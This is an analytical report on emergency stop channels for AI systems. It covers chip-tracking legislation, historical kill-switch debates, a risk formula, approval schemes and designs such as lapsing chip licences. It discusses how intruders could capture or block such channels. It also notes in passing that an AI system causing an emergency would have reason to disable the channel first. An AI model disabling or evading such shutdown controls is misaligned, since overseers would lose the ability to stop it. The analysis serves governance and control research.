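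The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location verification, says the software could not slow down or disable a chip, even one that had been moved to another country. If that is correct, location verification could help people decide whether to stop something, but it would not itself be a stop channel.

The bill could still lead to one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes it, the Commerce Department would have to assess whether chips need further security mechanisms, and the Senate version would involve the Defense Department too. Remote disabling could be among the options, but the assessment would not by itself make it mandatory.

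The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of the bill. By mid-July 2026, it was also due to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill with two other bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). It had not yet become law, and the defence bill could still change. One of the other two bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had passed the same House committee in January by 42 votes to 2. According to Lawfare, it would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversary nations. This would control where chips are sold but would not let anyone switch them off afterwards.

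## Whether a central AI stop channel is worth its risk

No government or company can currently stop AI systems everywhere at once, but some researchers think someone should be able to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large AI projects by refusing to renew the chips' permission to run.

In an emergency, a central stop channel would have to reach many systems quickly, and they would have to obey without being given a reason. The same properties made Stryker's console destructive once attackers had captured it. An intruder who captured a central stop channel could likewise disable everything that depends on AI, so the channel might do more harm than the emergencies it was built for.

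### Cars, cameras and electricity meters

Security experts made this argument about other devices years ago. In 2008, the car service OnStar was about to let police shut off a car's engine remotely, and Microsoft had applied for a patent on devices that would obey broadcast orders, such as silencing phones in a concert hall or disabling cameras in a locker room. Schneier warned in *Kill Switches and Remote Control* (2008) that such controls would require "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". Someone would have to decide who could limit a device, whether its owner could override the limit, and whether the authority could override the owner. A burglar who obtained the "no photography" command could use it to switch off security cameras.

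Schneier was mainly attacking the entertainment industry, which he suspected of wanting more control over people's electronics. He did not think every kill switch would fail, and he thought closed, specialised systems such as aircraft electronics were comparatively easy to secure. By that standard, a stop channel for one developer's own servers is much easier to secure than one that covers every developer, cloud company and chip.

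Two years later, Anderson and Fuloria's *Who Controls the off Switch?* (2010) warned about the remote off switch in smart electricity meters, which utilities were starting to install by the hundred million. Until then, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to target power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. The meters offered a new way, and the paper called such an attack "the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike". The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) reports that Anderson and Fuloria also thought a software error could cut off the supply, and that they suggested local overrides and shared control.

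The benefit of the switch was modest. Suppliers mainly wanted it so they could move customers who didn't pay to a prepaid tariff without a court order. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing the paper, questions whether the government should accept this reason. An AI stop channel is easier to defend in this respect because it might prevent a disaster.

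Britain went ahead with smart meters and later split control of critical commands between the suppliers and the Data Communications Company (DCC), though no known attack has tested this safeguard.

### How much of the risk is new

Anderson and Fuloria's argument depends on the meters giving attackers a power they did not have before. An AI stop channel often would not do that. Anyone who controls a developer's servers can already withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so an intruder there would not need a separate stop channel. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this as a control that is ready to use today. Adding a stop button to a console that can already do these things creates little extra risk, as long as nobody new gets access to it.

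The risk grows if someone besides the developer, such as a government agency, can also send the stop command, because an intruder could then attack either one. It also grows if one channel connects several developers. People who lost Fable 5 in June could use another model, but they would have no alternative if an intruder stopped every developer's models at once.

A remote off switch for chips would create a power that nobody can currently steal, so almost all of its risk would be new, as it was for the meters. But a stop channel could also achieve the most on chips in other people's hands, because the developer's own controls can't reach a stolen model running on a stranger's computers. Even a chip off switch would have gaps, because, as Ansari points out, a regulator has no single point of control if many people train a model together on scattered computers.

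### How easily people could undo a stop

Stopping an AI system usually destroys less than wiping a device. Anthropic's customers could use the models again as soon as the June suspension ended, whereas many Viasat customers needed new modems.

Electricity meters show that a remote shutdown can be harder to undo than it seems. A supplier can close a meter's switch as easily as it opened it, but in their 2011 survey *Smart meter security*, Anderson and Fuloria thought contractors might need a year or more after an attack to visit every home and replace the meters or their keys. They expected the government to let electricians bypass dead meters in the meantime. Recovery would be slow because attackers who controlled the system could also interfere with the software or keys the utility needed to restore power. An AI stop is therefore easy to undo only if the account that issues it can't also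 delete models, replace software or change who may restart the systems.

A temporary stop can still do lasting harm where other services depend on the AI. A hospital can't get back the hours its staff worked without a tool they relied on. An attacker could also stop defenders' AI tools just before breaking into their networks.

### Weighing the two risks

A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. A stop channel is worth having if

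p × A > q × M

Here p is the chance in a given year that someone needs the channel, A is the harm it would then avert, q is the chance that someone takes it over and misuses it, and M is the harm of that misuse. Both sides should include only what the channel adds to existing controls. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative case | p × A | q × M | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
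| Starting case | 1% × $5 billion = $50 million a year | 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year | Yes |
| Hospitals and other vital services depend on the systems | 1% × $5 billion = $50 million | 2% × $3 billion = $60 million | No |
| The operator has another way to stop the systems, which would avert 90% of the harm | 1% × $500 million = $5 million | 2% × $500 million = $10 million | No |
| Intruders could already cause nearly the same outage through existing servers | 1% × $5 billion = $50 million | 0.2% × $500 million = $1 million | Yes |

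The answer changes easily with the inputs, and p is the hardest to estimate because there is no record of such emergencies to count. If p in the starting case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the channel would no longer be worth having. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the channel would be worth having even at a probability of 0.01%, since the expected benefit would be $100 million a year.

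*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reserving controls on computing power for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, and adding safeguards such as judicial review. This could narrow the disagreement, because a channel that officials may use only in such cases is easier to justify than one they can use for every security concern. If the June order concerned only minor software flaws, as Anthropic believed, it would not have met this standard.

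Besides break-ins, the value of q should include the chance that a mistake like CrowdStrike's triggers a stop or that a legitimate holder of the power uses it badly. Supporters of hardware controls acknowledge the risk of misuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a government able to restrict particular users' chips at its discretion could abuse that power.

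The formula also assumes that the channel works when someone needs it, but the person or AI system that caused the emergency would have a reason to disable it first. If the channel worked only half the time, the left side would be half as large. An attacker can choose the worst moment to misuse the channel, as the Viasat attackers did on the night of the invasion, so M should reflect a bad day rather than an average one.

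### An 800-hour emergency stop

Some of the best protections against a captured console would ruin a stop channel. Suppose the console accepts no more than 100 commands an hour. In a three-hour attack like the one on Stryker, an intruder could wipe 300 devices instead of nearly 80,000. But stopping 80,000 AI systems would take an operator 800 hours, or more than 33 days.

Raising the cap to 10,000 an hour would cut the emergency stop to eight hours, but an intruder could then stop 2,500 systems in 15 minutes. No single cap works well for both emergencies and attacks, because the console can't distinguish between them. An operator can instead set limits according to how much a command destroys. For example, it could send a pause to every system immediately and keep the strict cap for deletions and software changes. An intruder could still pause everything, but the operator could restart the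 systems from an account the intruder didn't control.

A cap on commands also assumes one command per system. If all 80,000 systems use the same hosted model, the developer can stop them all with a single command that withdraws the model. An emergency stop would then be fast, but the cap would no longer slow down an intruder.

Requiring several people to approve a stop adds less delay. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of losing their key to an attacker in a given year and is unreachable 10% of the time, all independently.

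| Who must approve | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year | Chance that a real stop has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two officials | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three officials | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials makes a stop channel harder to misuse than relying on one official, because an attacker would have to compromise two accounts. It also makes the channel more reliable, because it still works if one official is unreachable. Collecting the second approval takes a few minutes, however, and the advantage shrinks if all three officials use the same login service or are away for the same holiday weekend, when attackers often strike.

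### Three designs

An operator can send AI systems a stop command, give them permission to run that lapses unless someone renews it, or rely on people at each site to switch them off, and these designs fail in different ways.

| Design | If the connection fails | If an attacker captures the central authority |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed stop command | Systems keep running | The attacker can stop every connected system |
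| Permission that lapses | Systems stop when their permission runs out | The attacker can keep systems running or, by withholding renewals, stop them |
| Local stops | Staff can still stop the systems | There is no central authority, so the attacker has to capture each site |

**A pushed command** is the fastest design, and it suits an operator that controls the systems and has a working connection to them. It does not work against someone who wants to avoid being stopped. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that an "off" signal cannot be sent reliably to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places.

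**Permission that lapses** solves this problem, because a hidden chip stops by itself. In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small "security blocks". A block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which shrinks with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing a small but essential function, such as routing data inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which a chip without a licence could keep running at reduced capacity.

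The length of a licence determines how fast an emergency stop works and how much time the operator has to respond to an attack. Suppose 80,000 systems have three-day licences that expire at evenly spread times. If the authority stops renewing them, about 1,100 will stop each hour and the last will stop after three days, which is slow for an emergency. But if an intruder blocked the renewals and the operator restored them after 12 hours, only a sixth of the systems would have stopped.

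One-hour licences would allow a much faster emergency stop than longer ones, but every system would shut down if the licensing service failed for 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty file. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup. Even then, the allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power, so a data centre that had a power cut while the licensing service was down could not restart its chips.

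A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the stop channel but would not shut down anyone else's chips. Destroying every copy of the key would be worse, because the chips could never get another licence. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places. He also suggests giving each batch of chips its own key and requiring several parties to sign a licence.

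Requiring more signatures doesn't always make this design safer. If all five members of a group have to sign each renewal, a thief needs five keys to keep chips running illegally, but anyone who captures or pressures one member can stop every chip by blocking that member's signature. If any three of the five can sign, both renewing a licence and blocking its renewal take three members.

**Local stops** are the hardest to take over from one central point, but they can be slow. Kaseya needed two days to persuade most of the customers with exposed servers to switch them off. Large data centres are fewer and have staff on site, so they could probably act much faster. But a local stop works only if the people there are willing to use it, so it would not stop a thief or a government that wanted to keep its AI running.

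It also matters whether the people on site can undo a stop. Anderson and Fuloria wanted households to be able to switch off a hijacked home energy controller by hand until its maker had repaired it. A hospital would similarly want to be able to override a malicious stop of its AI systems. But a smuggler would use such an override to keep stolen chips running, so it makes sense only where the operator trusts the people on site.

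### Nvidia against the chip kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to calls for chips that could be disabled remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a control would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a malicious stop could affect much more than AI laboratories.

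Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993. It was meant to keep messages private while giving the US government a way to read them, but researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act replied that their bill would require only location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the Clipper comparison fails because these checks would need only a software update that could not read data. The group also says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring one. The clause would not stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law.

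This reply defends location checks but mostly doesn't address Nvidia's case against off switches. Petrie's design, which he published a month after Nvidia's post, comes closer to answering that case. Nvidia objects to "secret" backdoors, but the design is public, and its main version stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. To run a stolen chip, someone would have to defeat most of its thousands of security blocks without damaging the chip.

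Nvidia's point about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because it applies to whoever issues the licences. Several parties could share that power, but Petrie does not discuss who should decide when to withhold a licence. Ansari reports that nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share control, or built a prototype that requires several parties to approve a large training run. One open question is what should happen if a party doesn't respond. He thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many countries would not accept chips that a foreign power could switch off.

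Petrie's design also has a weakness in its hardware. The chip's circuits permanently contain the public key that checks licences, which prevents tampering but also seems to mean that the authority could not replace a stolen signing key remotely, whereas a software vendor using TUF can. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and such a flaw would be much harder to repair than faulty software.

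Off switches in chips are still some years away. Ansari cites estimates that controls built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version for existing chips that might take less than a year, though it would be easier for someone with physical access to defeat.

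Tracking is advancing faster. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Three days earlier, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

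Nvidia introduced this software as an optional service. According to its technical description, the program that customers install is read-only, so it can report on chips but not stop them. It could become a stop channel only if a later version had more powers, so customers have good reason to check its updates.

### Whether IT management is a good comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens chip licensing to the feature that lets an owner deactivate a lost iPhone. Nvidia rejects the comparison because the phone feature is optional software under the user's control, while a hardware switch would be permanent. Nvidia's objection is fair for a personal phone, but Stryker's employees did not control the console that erased theirs. The option to turn the feature off also did not protect the Australian iPhone owners in 2014, who had left it on because it was useful.

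Petrie has a different reason for thinking that ordinary computer security is a misleading guide. An attacker needs to get past a company's defenses only once, but someone who wants to run his chips without permission has to get past thousands of separate locks. This difference is real, but it helps only against people who want to keep chips running. Someone who wants to stop them can attack the licensing service, which is much more like capturing an IT console.

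A stop channel could also be simpler than the consoles at Stryker or Kaseya, which IT staff use every day to install software, change settings and reset passwords. A stop channel needs very few commands, and if it works by pushing a stop command, its operator could keep the keys offline until an emergency. This would remove many of the openings attackers have used, although a channel that renews licences every few days could not stay offline in the same way. The drawback is that staff would get little practice with a channel they almost never use. They would need to test it on small groups of systems, or they might discover during an emergency that it doesn't work.
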